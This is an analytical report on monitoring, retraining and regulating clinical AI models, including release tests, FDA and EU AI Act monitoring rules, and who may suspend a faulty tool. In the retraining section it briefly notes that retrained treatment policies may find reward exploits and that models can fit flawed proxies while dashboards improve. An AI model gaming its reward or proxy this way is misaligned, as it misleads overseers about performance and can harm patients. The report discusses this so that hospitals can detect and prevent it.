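| Best possible schedule | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The shift detector triggered retraining equally often regardless of the cost. The forecasting method almost never triggered retraining when it was expensive, which was close to ideal. When retraining was cheap, the forecasting method still beat the detector, but it triggered retraining less than half as often as it should have.

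The paper also gives an upper limit of T − √(α ÷ L) on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over T periods, where α is the cost of one retraining and L is the most that one extra period of training data can change the error rate. This limit is too low by one. For example, if T = 1, α = 0.05 and L = 0.1, retraining could cut the error rate by 0.1 at a cost of 0.05, but the formula gives a limit of 0.29, which rules out even one retraining. Replacing T with T + 1 corrects this.

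For a hospital, the hardest step is deciding how much weight to give each type of error. The experiments counted every error equally, but a missed case of sepsis is much worse than a false alarm. The forecast also assumes that performance will keep changing roughly as it has before, which is least likely when a new disease arrives. Cost-based triggers are therefore better suited to gradual drift than to emergencies.

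### How retraining can make a model worse

A neural network updated on a small batch of recent patients can lose what it learned from earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In the Toronto simulation, more passes through the recent data led to forgetting and overfitting, in which a model learns chance details of its training data. Updating the model on more and more data from community hospitals also made it steadily worse at academic hospitals.

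Recent data may also come from an unusual period. A model refitted in April 2020 would have learned from wards with few elective patients and many COVID-19 cases, and might have done badly once normal admissions resumed. Using all past data reduces this risk but makes the model slow to adapt. By the last quarter of the first Perth study, the most recent quarter made up only about 3% of the training data, and the retrained models' bed error had risen over the six years. In the earlier version of the Toronto study, performance improved at first as the training window grew, but declined beyond 180 days.

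Retraining can also fit a model more closely to a flawed proxy, such as Medicare's sepsis codes, while every measure on the dashboard improves. Each time a treatment policy is retrained on a reward, the new search may find an exploit that the previous one did not. In either case, the hospital has to fix the label or reward before retraining.

### Tests before release

A hospital should set the pass marks before it trains the new version. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever measure makes the new version look best.

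1. Compare the old and new versions on the same recent patients, all of them seen after the training data end.
2. Repeat the comparison on patients from an ordinary earlier period, to check for forgetting.
3. Check calibration, then set a new alert threshold and count the alerts it would produce. The old threshold may not suit the new scores.
4. Check sensitivity and calibration in each important subgroup. Updates to the VA readmission model restored its overall calibration but lowered its sensitivity.
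5. Compare predictions with an outcome that doesn't share the label's flaws, and repeat any timing or stress tests that the old version had to pass.
6. Run the new version silently on the live data feed.

In the first test, only the patients on whom the two versions disagree can show which is more accurate. Suppose the versions give different answers for 100 of 2,000 patients, and the new one is right for 60 of those and the old one for 40. Accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the versions were equally good. The hospital would need more patients before concluding that the new version is better.

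If a subgroup is too small to draw firm conclusions about, a hospital can decide in advance how large a loss in performance it will tolerate and keep monitoring that group after release. Some updates may also need a regulator's approval.

A new version that passes can start on a few wards, with a written rule for going back to the old one. The old version is a safe fallback only if it still receives inputs in the format it expects, so the hospital should keep it running silently until the new one has proved reliable.

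## What do hospitals and regulators require and do?

A hospital can't always repair a model itself, because a vendor may own it and the law may treat it as a medical device. American and European regulators put most of the duty to monitor such devices on the vendor. They say much less about who in a hospital should act when an alarm goes off.

### Which software counts as a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets that exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that software has to meet four criteria:

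1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, as opposed to a patient or caregiver.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

A neural network that analyzes X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device. A readmission score calculated from diagnoses and past visits meets that criterion, so whether it is a device depends on the other three.

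The January guidance loosened the third criterion. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the new guidance drops that wording. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion", meaning it doesn't plan to apply the device rules. But the guidance still says that software fails the criterion if it gives a specific diagnostic or treatment directive, and the blog calls the change "a bit confusing". The vasopressin policy for septic shock would be a hard case, since waiting another hour is often reasonable too.

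A model's legal status therefore depends on its inputs and the kind of advice it gives, and little on how easily it drifts. If a score falls outside the definition of a device, the FDA's device rules don't apply to it, and the hospital may be the only organisation checking it. ECRI's *AI Resources* describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove more than half of a set of federal certification criteria, including some on clinical decision support.

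### Updates approved in advance

If a vendor retrains a device, the new version differs from the one the FDA reviewed. A predetermined change control plan lets the vendor get the FDA's agreement to specified updates in advance. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, their likely effects, and the methods for developing, testing and releasing them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the vendor can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one.

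Suppose the maker of a breast-screening system expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan might list one change, a new alert threshold for each scanner model. In the methods section, the maker might commit to testing each threshold on 5,000 examinations from that scanner and rejecting any that lowers sensitivity by more than two percentage points. In the section on effects, it might consider whether fewer recalls would delay diagnosis for women with dense breasts. After the FDA authorised the device and its plan, the maker could adjust the threshold within weeks of a new scanner's arrival.

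Plans like this suit drift better than proxy exploitation. A vendor can predict that scanners will change and that predicted risks will need recalibrating. Specifying a repair in advance is much harder when nobody has found the flaw yet, such as a label that measures spending instead of illness. Changing the label could also alter what the device predicts, which may require a new submission. If the plan tests each update against the same flawed label, the tests will not detect the flaw.

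### The FDA's work on devices in use

A change control plan is of little use unless someone notices that the device needs changing. In draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA wrote that manufacturers should generally "have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency then asked which measures organisations use to monitor performance, how they balance expert review with automated monitoring, what triggers a closer evaluation and how they respond when performance gets worse. The request states that it proposes no policy, and the comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

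One reply came from the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the association wants the amount of monitoring to depend on a device's risk. It also wants the FDA's system for reporting harm to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms.

The FDA has since taken a more practical step by contracting ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December, after its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described it at a conference on 18 November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method, and that Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value.

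According to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), ECRI will set up an advisory group, and participating hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data. ECRI will also test some devices in its own laboratory and publish results on a public dashboard. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 devices with AI functions, so the choice of devices and hospitals will matter a great deal.

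Twelve months of data from many hospitals should reveal differences between sites, like the ones that made a single alert threshold unworkable for Epic's sepsis model. But twelve months is a short period for finding slow drift, like the gradual fall in kidney injuries at Veterans Affairs hospitals.

ECRI also runs a network where hospitals report problems with medical devices, and in August 2026 it extended the network to AI tools. ECRI sorts and investigates each report, then shares its findings with whoever submitted it. The network should work well for sudden, visible failures but is unlikely to catch a hidden pattern like the racial gap in cost-based risk scores.

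### Europe's monitoring duty starts in 2028

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains that a revision negotiated this year left them in that class. The current text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider, usually the vendor, to:

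- set up a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks
- collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, which may include data from the hospitals using it
- check that the system still meets the Act's requirements
- examine, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems
- write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation

The fourth duty is sensible, given that two models in a simulated hospital lowered each other's effective accuracy. A vendor that already has a monitoring plan under the medical device rules can add these elements to it, provided the result gives equivalent protection. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which vendors will not have to use.

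None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that this includes medical devices. Systems that the Act lists by use, such as emergency patient triage, come under the rules on 2 December 2027.

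The postponement covers the chapter that classifies high-risk systems and sets their requirements, and Article 72 is in a different one. But Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems and requires monitoring them against those requirements, so it can have little effect on a medical device before 2028. Until then, vendors still have monitoring duties under the EU's medical device regulations.

Older models may stay exempt for longer, because a vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new obligations. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, but the regulation's explanation of it doesn't settle whether retraining counts as such a change. The rule could discourage vendors from updating their models, even though a model that never changes is the most exposed to drift.

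The rules may change again before they take effect. The Commission must decide by August 2027 which of the Act's other requirements it can relax where device law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal that would make the medical device rules the main framework.

### How much monitoring takes place?

Few AI devices have been tested for their effect on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Lunde linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search used one trial registry and one database of publications, so it probably missed some studies. Even if it missed nine out of ten outcome evaluations, only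 about 2% of devices would have one. Hospitals therefore have no measured benefit to use as a baseline for most devices.

There is less evidence about what happens after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal process for clinicians to oversee the system once it was in use. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" at launch, but the review can't show this. Researchers often write up a project soon after it starts, and they may not mention routine oversight. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample of deployments, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be compatible with its existing in up to 22% of deployments.

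Other industries don't offer a well-tested model to copy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from elsewhere, including tool vendors. Seventy-eight of the sources presented a monitoring method or tool.

| How the source evaluated its method or tool | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 24 |
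| Live production system | 9 |

A hospital buying a monitoring product should therefore ask for evidence from live use, and may well find there is none. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from vendors and other non-academic sources. Naveed and colleagues also found that software does much of the observation and detection, while people still do most of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and responding to them. No source covered a whole production system, from incoming data to the decisions people make with the output, which makes it harder to trace a fault to its origin.

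### Who receives the alarm?

Davis and colleagues propose that hospitals combine four kinds of monitoring and suggest who should lead each. The last column applies their scheme to earlier cases.

| Approach | Led by | A problem it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive: build models on stable relationships | Data scientists, with clinicians | A model that depends on one hospital's ordering habits |
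| Preemptive: prepare for planned changes | Clinicians, informatics and IT staff | Boston's new codes for heart rate |
| Responsive: track data and performance | Data scientists, with clinicians | Growing overprediction of kidney injury |
| Reactive: respond to users' complaints | Clinicians, informatics and IT staff | Michigan's surge of sepsis alerts |

The preemptive approach probably gives a hospital with few data scientists the most benefit for the effort. It needs a list of every model in use and the inputs each one depends on, so that someone planning a software change can see which models it will affect. Staff can use it without waiting for outcomes or a large sample, but they can't use it to anticipate a new disease or a gradual change in patients.

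In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. They divide oversight into at least three layers. Their main example is a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. In real time, a radiologist can correct the result for one patient. At the system level, a senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for drift, and developers may retrain the tool. At the compliance level, a hospital officer enforces legal and contractual duties and can insist on retraining.

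Schabacker asked hospitals, "Who has the authority?" Health Data Management separates this into three decisions: overriding a single result, suspending the tool across a unit, and returning it to use. The table below shows how a hospital could assign these decisions for the brain-scan tool, using invented people and deadlines.

| Decision | Who can make it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Override one result | The radiologist reading the scan | Immediately |
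| Suspend the tool | The radiologist in charge of the shift, or the safety officer | Within an hour of a serious alarm |
| Find the cause | The safety officer, a data scientist and the vendor | First report by the next working day |
| Bring the tool back | The senior radiologist and the safety officer together | After it passes tests set in advance |

Either the senior radiologist or the safety officer can switch the tool off, but both have to agree before it goes back on. This makes sense if radiologists can easily work without the tool. If they depend on it to find urgent scans, the hospital also needs a substitute, such as having a person sort the queue.

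The deadlines should reflect the harm a delay could cause. Suppose the tool checks 40 scans a day, 5% of them show bleeding, and a new scanner lowers the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The tool then misses about 0.6 more bleeds a day. If the shift leader can suspend it the same day, roughly one extra patient loses the early warning. If the decision has to wait a month for a committee, about 18 patients do. Radiologists would still read those scans, but some would read them later.

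A written protocol may not work in practice, so Health Data Management recommends drills and reviews of past incidents. Schabacker similarly points out that requiring a clinician to look at every AI reading doesn't show how often clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. A hospital could measure this by inserting test cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers notice, with safeguards to keep the test results out of real patients' care.

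### Should the vendor or the hospital be responsible?

The argument for making the vendor responsible is that it knows how it trained the model, can change it, and can pool data from many customers to find general faults sooner. But the vendor has a commercial reason to choose measures that make the model look good, and it often can't see what happened to patients afterwards.

Hospitals have those outcomes, and they know when their own laboratory tests, staff or patients change. They are also the ones who can stop using the model immediately. But many have no data scientists to spare, and a contract may prevent them from examining the model or even seeing its raw scores.

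Epic's sepsis model shows why hospitals and vendors need each other to find and fix a model's faults. Hospital researchers exposed the first version's weakness, but only the vendor could rebuild it. Many organisations were slow to switch to the new version, which couldn't help their patients until they installed it.

Shared responsibility is therefore the most realistic arrangement, but the vendor and the hospital can each assume that the other is monitoring the model, so the contract should state who measures what. The vendor could reasonably monitor the model across all its customers, announce updates and repair faults, while the hospital checks local outcomes, sets its own threshold and keeps the power to suspend the model. The hospital would need access to scores and version numbers, and the vendor would need outcome data. Schabacker also wants suppliers to disclose what data they used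 to develop and test a product, in something like a nutrition label.

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, vendors are expected to use data from hospitals. Article 26, which will apply to medical devices from the same date in 2028, requires hospitals to monitor high-risk systems according to the vendor's instructions. If a hospital has reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. The hospital has to decide which member of staff will do this, including overnight.

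### Do the rules cover proxy exploitation?

The FDA's request for comment discusses drift at length, but neither it nor Article 72 mentions proxy exploitation. The FDA comes closest when it asks how organisations measure safety and effectiveness, and how they use clinical outcomes to update their models. Article 72 requires data on "performance", which a vendor might report as agreement with its training label, a standard the cost-based risk score would have met.

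It would help if regulators required each monitoring plan to name and report both the model's proxy and at least one separate measure of the goal. The Commission's template, due in 2027, would be a convenient place for this requirement. Naveed and colleagues also list validating proxies among six priorities for improving monitoring across industries.

Finding the flaw in the cost-based score required data on patients' race. The 2026 European regulation now lets vendors and hospitals process such sensitive data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. The regulation states that this permission does not oblige hospitals, or vendors of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias.
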